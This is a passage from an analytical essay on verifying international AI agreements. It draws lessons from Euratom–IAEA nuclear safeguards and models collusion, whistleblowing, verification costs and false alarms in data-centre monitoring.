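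Some Americans saw the difficulty too. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told President Johnson in December 1966 that Moscow would never accept the "inspection of our allies by our allies". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had no doubts about Euratom itself, but expected other regions to form small "families" of nations that inspected their own members. A memorandum to the US national security adviser suggested the names "Sovatom" and "Arabatom" for such groups.

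Euratom was more independent of its members than the complaint implied. A declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State records Foster's argument that Euratom legally owned all the members' civilian bomb-usable material, and that at four sites the local government's own officials needed Euratom's consent to inspect. France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which Germany had occupied a generation earlier, had their own reasons to watch for a German bomb. Moscow's motives were also mixed, since it refused any inspection of its own civilian plants.

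Still, I think the Soviet side was right about the structure. All six governments belonged to NATO, so Moscow saw them as a group that could collude, and nobody outside that group controlled a layer of verification. Even if Euratom was honest, Moscow had no way to check.

The solution came from an analogy with company accounts. Euratom would keep the books, and the IAEA would check them from time to time, like an outside accountant. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) credits the idea to the deputy director of the US arms control agency. Bunn, an American negotiator, worked out the text informally with Timerbaev, who suggested that states could sign agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which allowed for Euratom without naming it.

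Neither delegation had permission to agree to this, so Bunn's side cabled the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviet side sent it to Moscow as an American one. This was harmless collusion by rivals' representatives against their own governments, although Foster told Rusk the truth.

The treaty makes the IAEA responsible for the conclusion and, as Goldschmidt explains, treats Euratom's inspections like any state's own accounting system. How well this works depends on how many inspections the IAEA rechecks and who chooses them. Suppose it rechecks one Euratom inspection in ten, picked at random, and a recheck exposes a false report 80 per cent of the time. The chance of exposing a single false report is then 8 per cent, but the chance of exposing at least one of 30 is 92 per cent. If Euratom could choose which inspections the IAEA rechecked, the chance would be close to zero.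 The same doubt applies to ABACC, the joint agency of Brazil and Argentina, because the two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's violations, and the remedy is the same.

### Two powers with the same reason to cheat

Third states may lack the means to check the two leading AI powers. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could rely on the United States to verify and enforce China's compliance, and on China to do the same for the United States, because each would want to catch the other. This is reasonable for violations that give one power an edge over the other, but it seems weaker for any rules in the agreement that protect everyone else.

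| Violation by one leading power | Would the other want to report it? | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly training a stronger military model | Yes, it could be the target | The other power's allies |
| Withholding AI benefits promised to poorer states | Hardly, if it is withholding them too | The states that were to receive them |
| Using AI to spy on third states, against the rules | Perhaps not, if it does the same | The states it spies on |
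| Releasing a risky model without the required tests | Only if it fears the harm more than it wants the same freedom | Everyone the model could harm |

For the two middle rows, layers held only by the two powers give almost no protection against collusion, however accurate the equipment. The NPT talks, though not an example of cheating, suggest how quickly rivals can act together against other states. Goldschmidt writes that once Washington and Moscow had settled their main disagreement in late 1966, they were ready to face the states without nuclear weapons together, even during the Vietnam War. They and Britain delayed a conference at which those states hoped to win concessions.

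Collusion between a government and its own companies is easier to recognise. Most computer security research assumes that the user can trust somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but Baker and colleagues assume that designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all work together on their government's orders. An agreement that assigns the chips, the cables and the power meters to three companies from the host's country gives the host all three layers.

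A company might also cheat without its government's knowledge, and if the government found out, it might ignore the cheating because it benefits from the company's lead. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations on their own territory. They would normally find out before a foreign verifier did, so failing to report would suggest that they were involved.

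Two powers can also collude without planning to. Each discovers that the other is cheating and keeps quiet as long as the other does. Suppose each gains *G* from its own violation, loses *L* from the other's and would pay *C* if exposed. While both stay silent, each ends up with *G* − *L*. If one reports, the other reports back, both violations end and both pay *C*. Silence is better for both whenever

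*G* − *L* > −*C*, or in other words *L* < *G* + *C*.

A higher penalty makes silence more attractive, so a penalty that deters a lone cheat can also keep two cheats from reporting each other. With *G* = 5, *L* = 8 and *C* = 10, each power ends up at −3, which is worse than if neither had cheated, but reporting would leave it at −10. An amnesty for whoever reports first would raise the reporter's outcome to 0. Negotiators would have to limit the amnesty, perhaps to one use and only after the reporter has given up what it gained. Otherwise a power could cheat for three years and then report first.

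### A layer for the injured party

The most direct remedy is to give a layer to a party the violation would hurt. If the agreement promises AI benefits to poorer states, some of those states should hold a layer that shows whether the benefits arrive. If the two powers collude and hold every layer that covers the violation, adding one honest outside layer with a 20 per cent miss rate cuts the chance of a miss from 100 to 20 per cent.

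Small states may give in to pressure from large ones, so it would be safer to involve several. Suppose three injured states each hold a separate layer. Each has a one-in-four chance of giving in and otherwise misses the violation 20 per cent of the time. Each state's chance of failing is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40 per cent, and the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the states give in independently of one another, which is doubtful if all three depend on the same power for trade or weapons.

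The injured party may also have a motive to invent violations, so it should hold evidence that others can check, such as signed readings, but not the power to decide whether a violation occurred. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes a cryptographic version of this, in which an honest party that detects cheating also receives a certificate it can publish to convince outsiders without revealing its own inputs. A dishonest party can't forge a certificate to frame an innocent one. The paper argues that most cheaters fear public humiliation enough to be deterred by even a small chance of detection. This may be optimistic for a state that has already withstood sanctions.

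The same kind of proof would help if people were paid for reports. A large reward attracts false accusations as well as true ones, and a false accusation takes up the host's time and may lead to an intrusive inspection. Paying only for evidence that outsiders can confirm would discourage liars, but it would also exclude honest technicians who saw something but couldn't copy it.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

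Two governments that agree to hide a violation also need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues count 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 222 to Meta's Llama 3. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 57 per cent in a group of 85, 89 per cent in a group of 222 and about 10 per cent in a group of ten. A careful government would therefore keep the group small and choose people much less likely than that to talk.

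Tampering with other layers also requires people. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, and that many employees find out about it. The staff who build and maintain data centres aren't on the lists of contributors, but some of them would notice an unexplained cable.

Baker and colleagues suggest that as AI takes over engineering work, an agreement could require companies to train the AI systems that do it to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could have this training removed, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

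A whistleblower programme works only if the report reaches someone who will act on it. Baker and colleagues prefer confidential programmes with a narrow scope, which protect the host's legitimate secrets. Reports that go only to the other leading power will achieve nothing if that power is keeping quiet too. An agreement could send every report to a panel that includes the injured states, or let a whistleblower go to a wider group if nobody answers within a fixed time. The host would reasonably object that this gives more people access to its secrets.

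Regular interviews give employees a routine chance to talk without drawing attention to themselves, but they need the host's cooperation. Intelligence agencies may not need it, so their layer is the hardest for a host to take over. Baker and colleagues advise against giving an international agency its own spies, partly because this would expose states to new intelligence risks. The work would therefore stay with national agencies, and the best ones mostly belong to the powers that might be colluding.

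Several weaker intelligence services can together have a good chance of discovering a violation, even if each alone does not. If the two leading powers keep quiet and five other states each have an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering the violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. It would be lower if the five relied on the same sources, and lower still if they got most of their intelligence from one of the two powers.

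Intelligence findings are also hard to use as evidence. A state may lose its source if it reveals how it learned something, but otherwise other states can't check its accusation. Such findings are probably most useful for deciding where to inspect, because inspectors can show everyone what they find.

### Publishing the evidence

Two powers gain nothing by agreeing to stay silent about each other's violations if everyone else has the evidence. Under the CTBT, every member can have the signed readings from the monitoring stations, so two nuclear powers that agreed to ignore each other's tests would also need the other members to ignore the readings. An AI agreement could not sensibly give a data centre's traffic to 187 states, but it could give them the hashes of the records that inspectors had checked and each layer-holder's verdict on those records.

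The holders could commit to their verdicts and then reveal them together, as the two sides do with their random numbers in the gateway's coin flip. Neither power could then see the other's verdict before deciding whether to report. The two powers could still agree in advance to say "pass" every time, and third states could not repeat the checks.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let third states such as Chile or Kenya check that a declared model produced a declared answer, even if Washington and Beijing both preferred that nobody did. Xia and colleagues point out that anyone can check such a proof, and that the check depends on cryptographic assumptions rather than trust in a chip vendor. With reruns, a state that ran none of the machines can't confirm the result for itself. Proofs are still slow to make, however, and it would take some pressure to get the two powers to publish them. The two would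 also still have to admit inspectors to look for undeclared computers.

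## What separation costs, and what happens when layers disagree

Each additional party in charge of a layer makes collusion harder but adds expense and delay. Rivals who split the work duplicate equipment and staff, design more slowly because either side can veto a part, and have to guard devices in each other's buildings. The host loses some working time, and attackers gain new targets where the rivals' parts meet. The best figures on these burdens are Euratom's, for duplicate staff.

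### How Euratom and the IAEA stopped doing everything twice

After the IAEA began checking Euratom's work, both agencies sent inspectors to the same plants. At some plants, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors, and at others the two formed joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked at the IAEA, describe the resulting waste in *Safeguards in the European Union*. The IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990. They assume that Euratom took at least as many, and estimate that about half the total would have been enough. The agencies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

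In April 1992 the two agencies agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Its main principle was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that both could rely on the result. They also agreed to share instruments, laboratories and training. At ordinary reactors, one inspector from either agency could carry out the quarterly inspections between annual stocktakes.

| Where | IAEA inspection before, in person-days a year | After |
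|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| A plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel | About 650 | 330 |
| Another mixed-fuel plant | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later |
| All the Euratom states under IAEA inspection | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

The partnership accounts for only part of the fall, because two large facilities had shut down and the plant in the second row wasn't fully operating. But the German plant's figure fell by 85 per cent, mainly because the IAEA stopped making more visits than its own rules required and sent one inspector to each interim inspection.

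Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told its Board that a partnership with Euratom was acceptable but delegating the agency's tasks to it was not. The two differ little when one person does the job for both agencies. Suppose an inspector misses a given problem 20 per cent of the time. Two inspectors working independently would both miss it 4 per cent of the time. If one inspector does the job and a colleague from the other agency repeats only one job in ten, the problem would be missed 18.4 per cent of the time.

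The real loss was probably smaller, because two inspectors checking the same containers and paperwork together were never independent. The cameras are a clearer loss. Euratom's staff could install and remove the sealed units, and in 1995 the agencies were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one system. In return, the IAEA could send inspectors to the new states of the former Soviet Union, where they probably learned more than they would have by observing Euratom's inspections.

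### Vetoes and spare copies

For warhead detectors, the main burden has been development time. The AVNG took about eight years to go from published requirements to a demonstration. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) call the development of trusted equipment "arduous and costly" and add that each device usually meets only one need. Treaty negotiations are too short for a full engineering cycle, so a laboratory has to guess years ahead what the negotiators will allow. After decades of work, only one radiation detector, a simple neutron counter, has been used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons.

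Unfinished equipment can also hold back an agreement. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) lists unresolved questions about authentication among the reasons the Trilateral Initiative stalled, along with a loss of political momentum.

Random selection, where the verifier picks one copy to use and others to take apart, multiplies the cost of every machine. With ten fresh copies for each of five visits, the two sides would build and guard 50 detectors to use five. MacArthur and colleagues say people often invoke the method but don't understand its practicalities well, and the trade-off between confidence and cost needs more study.

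The spending also has no natural end. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". In one experiment he cites, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities added to the silicon during manufacture. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A laboratory can always run one more test, so negotiators have to decide when to stop.

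Polack and colleagues want to save money by building detectors from standard modules, each of which both sides would examine only once. Two earlier Sandia systems shared a processor, which cut design costs. If the two sides supply alternating modules in a chain, each controls what goes into and comes out of the other's parts. But a chain of five modules has four joints between rivals' parts, and a hidden signal could cross any of them. The proposed defence is to let data flow in only one direction, so that a later module can't flip a hidden switch in an earlier one.

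### What a data centre would pay

For AI there are only cost targets and estimates. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya expects that political and commercial acceptance will require a system that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, so the two limits are $300 million and $30 million.

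The network gateway looks cheap by this standard. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a first test to cost less than paying the small team that would build it in a few months. A programmable chip priced at $4,000 or less could hash about 410 gigabits a second using 13 per cent of its circuits. In their worst case, 100,000 AI chips would send out about 320 gigabits a second.

Storage costs more. In the same worst case, hard drives for a year of the host's outgoing data would cost about 22.5 million euros, most of a $30 million budget. A real host should pay far less, since it could compress the data and put several tokens in each packet.

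These estimates leave out the guards, on whom the whole design depends. Keeping one guard from each side at a post around the clock takes almost ten full-time people, because a year has 8,760 hours and each person works about 1,800 of them. At $200,000 per person, ten posts would cost about $19 million a year, or nearly $100 million over five years, which is about 3 per cent of the price of the chips. The salary and the number of posts are assumptions, but guards could easily cost more than all the electronics.

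The cost is very different if every chip needs its own device. Baker and colleagues say that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Covering only the nearly 4 million chips that Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in 2023 would take millions of devices, compared with about 1,000 gateways at one for every 4,000 chips. To stay within 1 per cent, each device could cost no more than $300, including installation.

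The host also loses time. The gateway's short buffer is hardly noticeable, but memory wipes are more disruptive. A half-hour wipe every day would use up 2 per cent of the chips' time, and a weekly one 0.3 per cent. Exact re-runs add work for engineers, who have to check after each software update that the results are still repeatable. If these measures slow ordinary work too much, even honest hosts will want to move that work to computers that the agreement doesn't cover.

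Harack and colleagues think verifying data centres could become possible within a few years, given serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast.

### One false alarm a day

If the verifier's cluster reruns a recorded answer and gets a different one, while the host's cluster gets a match, there are several possible causes. The host may have lied about which model it used, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in one machine's memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. The mismatch looks the same in each case. The host has reason to blame the verifier's machine, and the verifier has reason to blame the host, whatever they believe. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

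Some mismatches do point towards one party. If the host can't produce data that match a hash, Cankaya counts it as an outright failure by the host, which was responsible for keeping the records. But an honest host can fail this way too. If broken drives have destroyed 1 per cent of its records, about 32 of 3,200 random daily challenges will fail. A second copy would prevent nearly all of these failures, but it would double the storage bill.

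A rerun that gives the wrong answer is more ambiguous, because the host may have declared false settings or done different work, or something may have broken. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room, and the two sides have to investigate without knowing whose machine is wrong.

Cankaya expects an agreement to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even very rare errors will turn up regularly. A million checks a day, with one false alarm per million, would produce about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If the host also cheats once that year and a check catches it, the real alarm will be one of about 366.

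A verifier that treats every alarm as a violation will destroy the agreement within weeks. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of what can happen when governments act on ambiguous technical evidence. One remedy is to run fewer checks. Random sampling needs only 3,200 checks a day, which at the same error rate would raise a false alarm about once every ten months.

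### Hiding among the false alarms

A verifier used to false alarms may start to ignore real ones, and a patient cheat could exploit this. A single detection also proves little if the host can blame a malfunction.

To see the effect on deterrence, take the condition for a host that keeps its gain, *q* × *C* > *G*, and add *a*, the chance that an investigation pins a real violation on the host. Cheating then doesn't pay when

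*q* × *a* × *C* > *G*.

If the chance of detection *q* is close to 1 and *a* is one half, the penalty *C* has to be about twice the gain *G*. If only one violation in ten ends in a firm finding, *C* has to be ten times *G*.

False alarms can hide only a limited amount of cheating, because a host that cheats on a large scale produces many more alarms than the usual faults do. The table shows how much of a 200,000-chip data centre a host could devote to cheating before the number of alarms doubled, assuming that a check on a false record always raises an alarm.

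| False alarm rate | False alarms from a million checks | Chips used for cheating when the alarms double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

At the lowest false-alarm rate, the cover amounts to a fifth of one chip. That rate may be realistic for exact comparisons, such as whether two hashes match. It is much less likely for an AI inspector judging whether a conversation was about a banned weapon, and nobody yet knows how often such inspectors would raise false alarms across a whole fleet.

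Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, the verifier can look at the total number of alarms. At 3,200 checks a day, it should expect about 960 false alarms in 30 days, with a standard deviation of about 31. A host that cheats on 0.1 per cent of its records would add about 95 alarms, roughly three standard deviations, giving the verifier good reason to investigate after a month.

This works only if the verifier knows the normal rate. A clever host would try to inflate that rate from the start by running a faulty system during the trial period, so the verifier needs figures from elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's published record of training Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, to estimate about 96 hardware failures a day in a data centre with 200,000 chips. A host that reported 200 a day would have to explain the difference. If the two states inspect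 each other, each can also compare the other's alarms with those in its own data centres.

Rechecking stored records with better software helps too, since a cheat that passed for a glitch in March may not in November.

The reply is weakest for rules that a single answer can break. One forbidden conversation raises one alarm, as a cosmic ray does, and statistics can't distinguish the two, so the two sides have to find out what caused that particular alarm.

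### Ways to settle it

Cankaya wants the host and the verifier to agree in advance on a staged procedure in which the host discloses a little more at each step, until they can attribute the mismatch to a technical error or to malice. He leaves the steps to negotiators. One version might run like this:

1. Every cluster repeats the check. A stray bit flip will almost never happen twice.
2. The clusters repeat it on spare machines. If the mismatch disappears when one machine is replaced, that machine was probably faulty.
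3. Engineers from both sides compare software versions and error logs inside the sealed room, without reading the customer's text.
4. The verifier receives the hashes of the suspicious records and can demand an inspection.

If each of the first three steps explains 90 per cent of the false alarms that reach it, only about one every three years will reach the fourth. But the steps also give a verifier that wants the host's secrets a reason to cause alarms, because each one reveals a little more.

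An agreed fault budget limits this. If the two sides expect 365 false alarms a year, they might set the limit at 425, which an honest system would exceed in well under one year in a hundred. A dishonest device could still add about 60 deliberate faults. Cankaya counts each as a leak of one bit, but a device that can choose which of a million checks to spoil conveys about 20 bits with each fault. Thirteen faults could then leak a 256-bit encryption key. The clusters should therefore release results in large batches, so the verifier learns only that something in a batch failed.

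A third party's computer gives a faster answer. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay explaining Cankaya's proposal, suggests passing disputed records to a neutral party's machine in the same room, so that the secrets don't have to leave. If two of the three machines agree, the third is almost certainly faulty, because the chance of two independent one-in-a-million faults on the same check is one in a trillion. This reasoning fails if the two machines that agree share a software library or a chip maker. It is safer to let a majority decide only whom to investigate, and to keep the rule that every cluster must approve what leaves the room.

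The essay also suggests sending inspectors. They can find things that no cluster would detect, such as a splitter on the wrong cable, but they take days to arrive and may see more than the host would like. Stationing them nearby removes the delay. For two decades, American inspectors worked outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

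If inspectors can't settle the matter either, it becomes a diplomatic problem. American and Soviet arms treaties usually had a joint commission to handle such disputes, but the commission of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty failed to resolve the accusations that ended that treaty in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues, one of whom helped negotiate the treaty, advise raising doubts early and, where possible, confidentially, because public accusations tend to harden positions. A commission can clear up a misunderstanding much more easily than it can get a party that is cheating to admit it.

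Confidential talks also make it easier for two powers to agree to ignore each other's violations, which is the reason for publishing the evidence. A deadline could allow both private talks and publication. The commission might have 60 days to settle a dispute in private, after which every member of the agreement would receive each layer-holder's verdict. A guilty host could use that time to prepare excuses, but it couldn't change the disputed records without being detected, because the verifier would already have their hashes.
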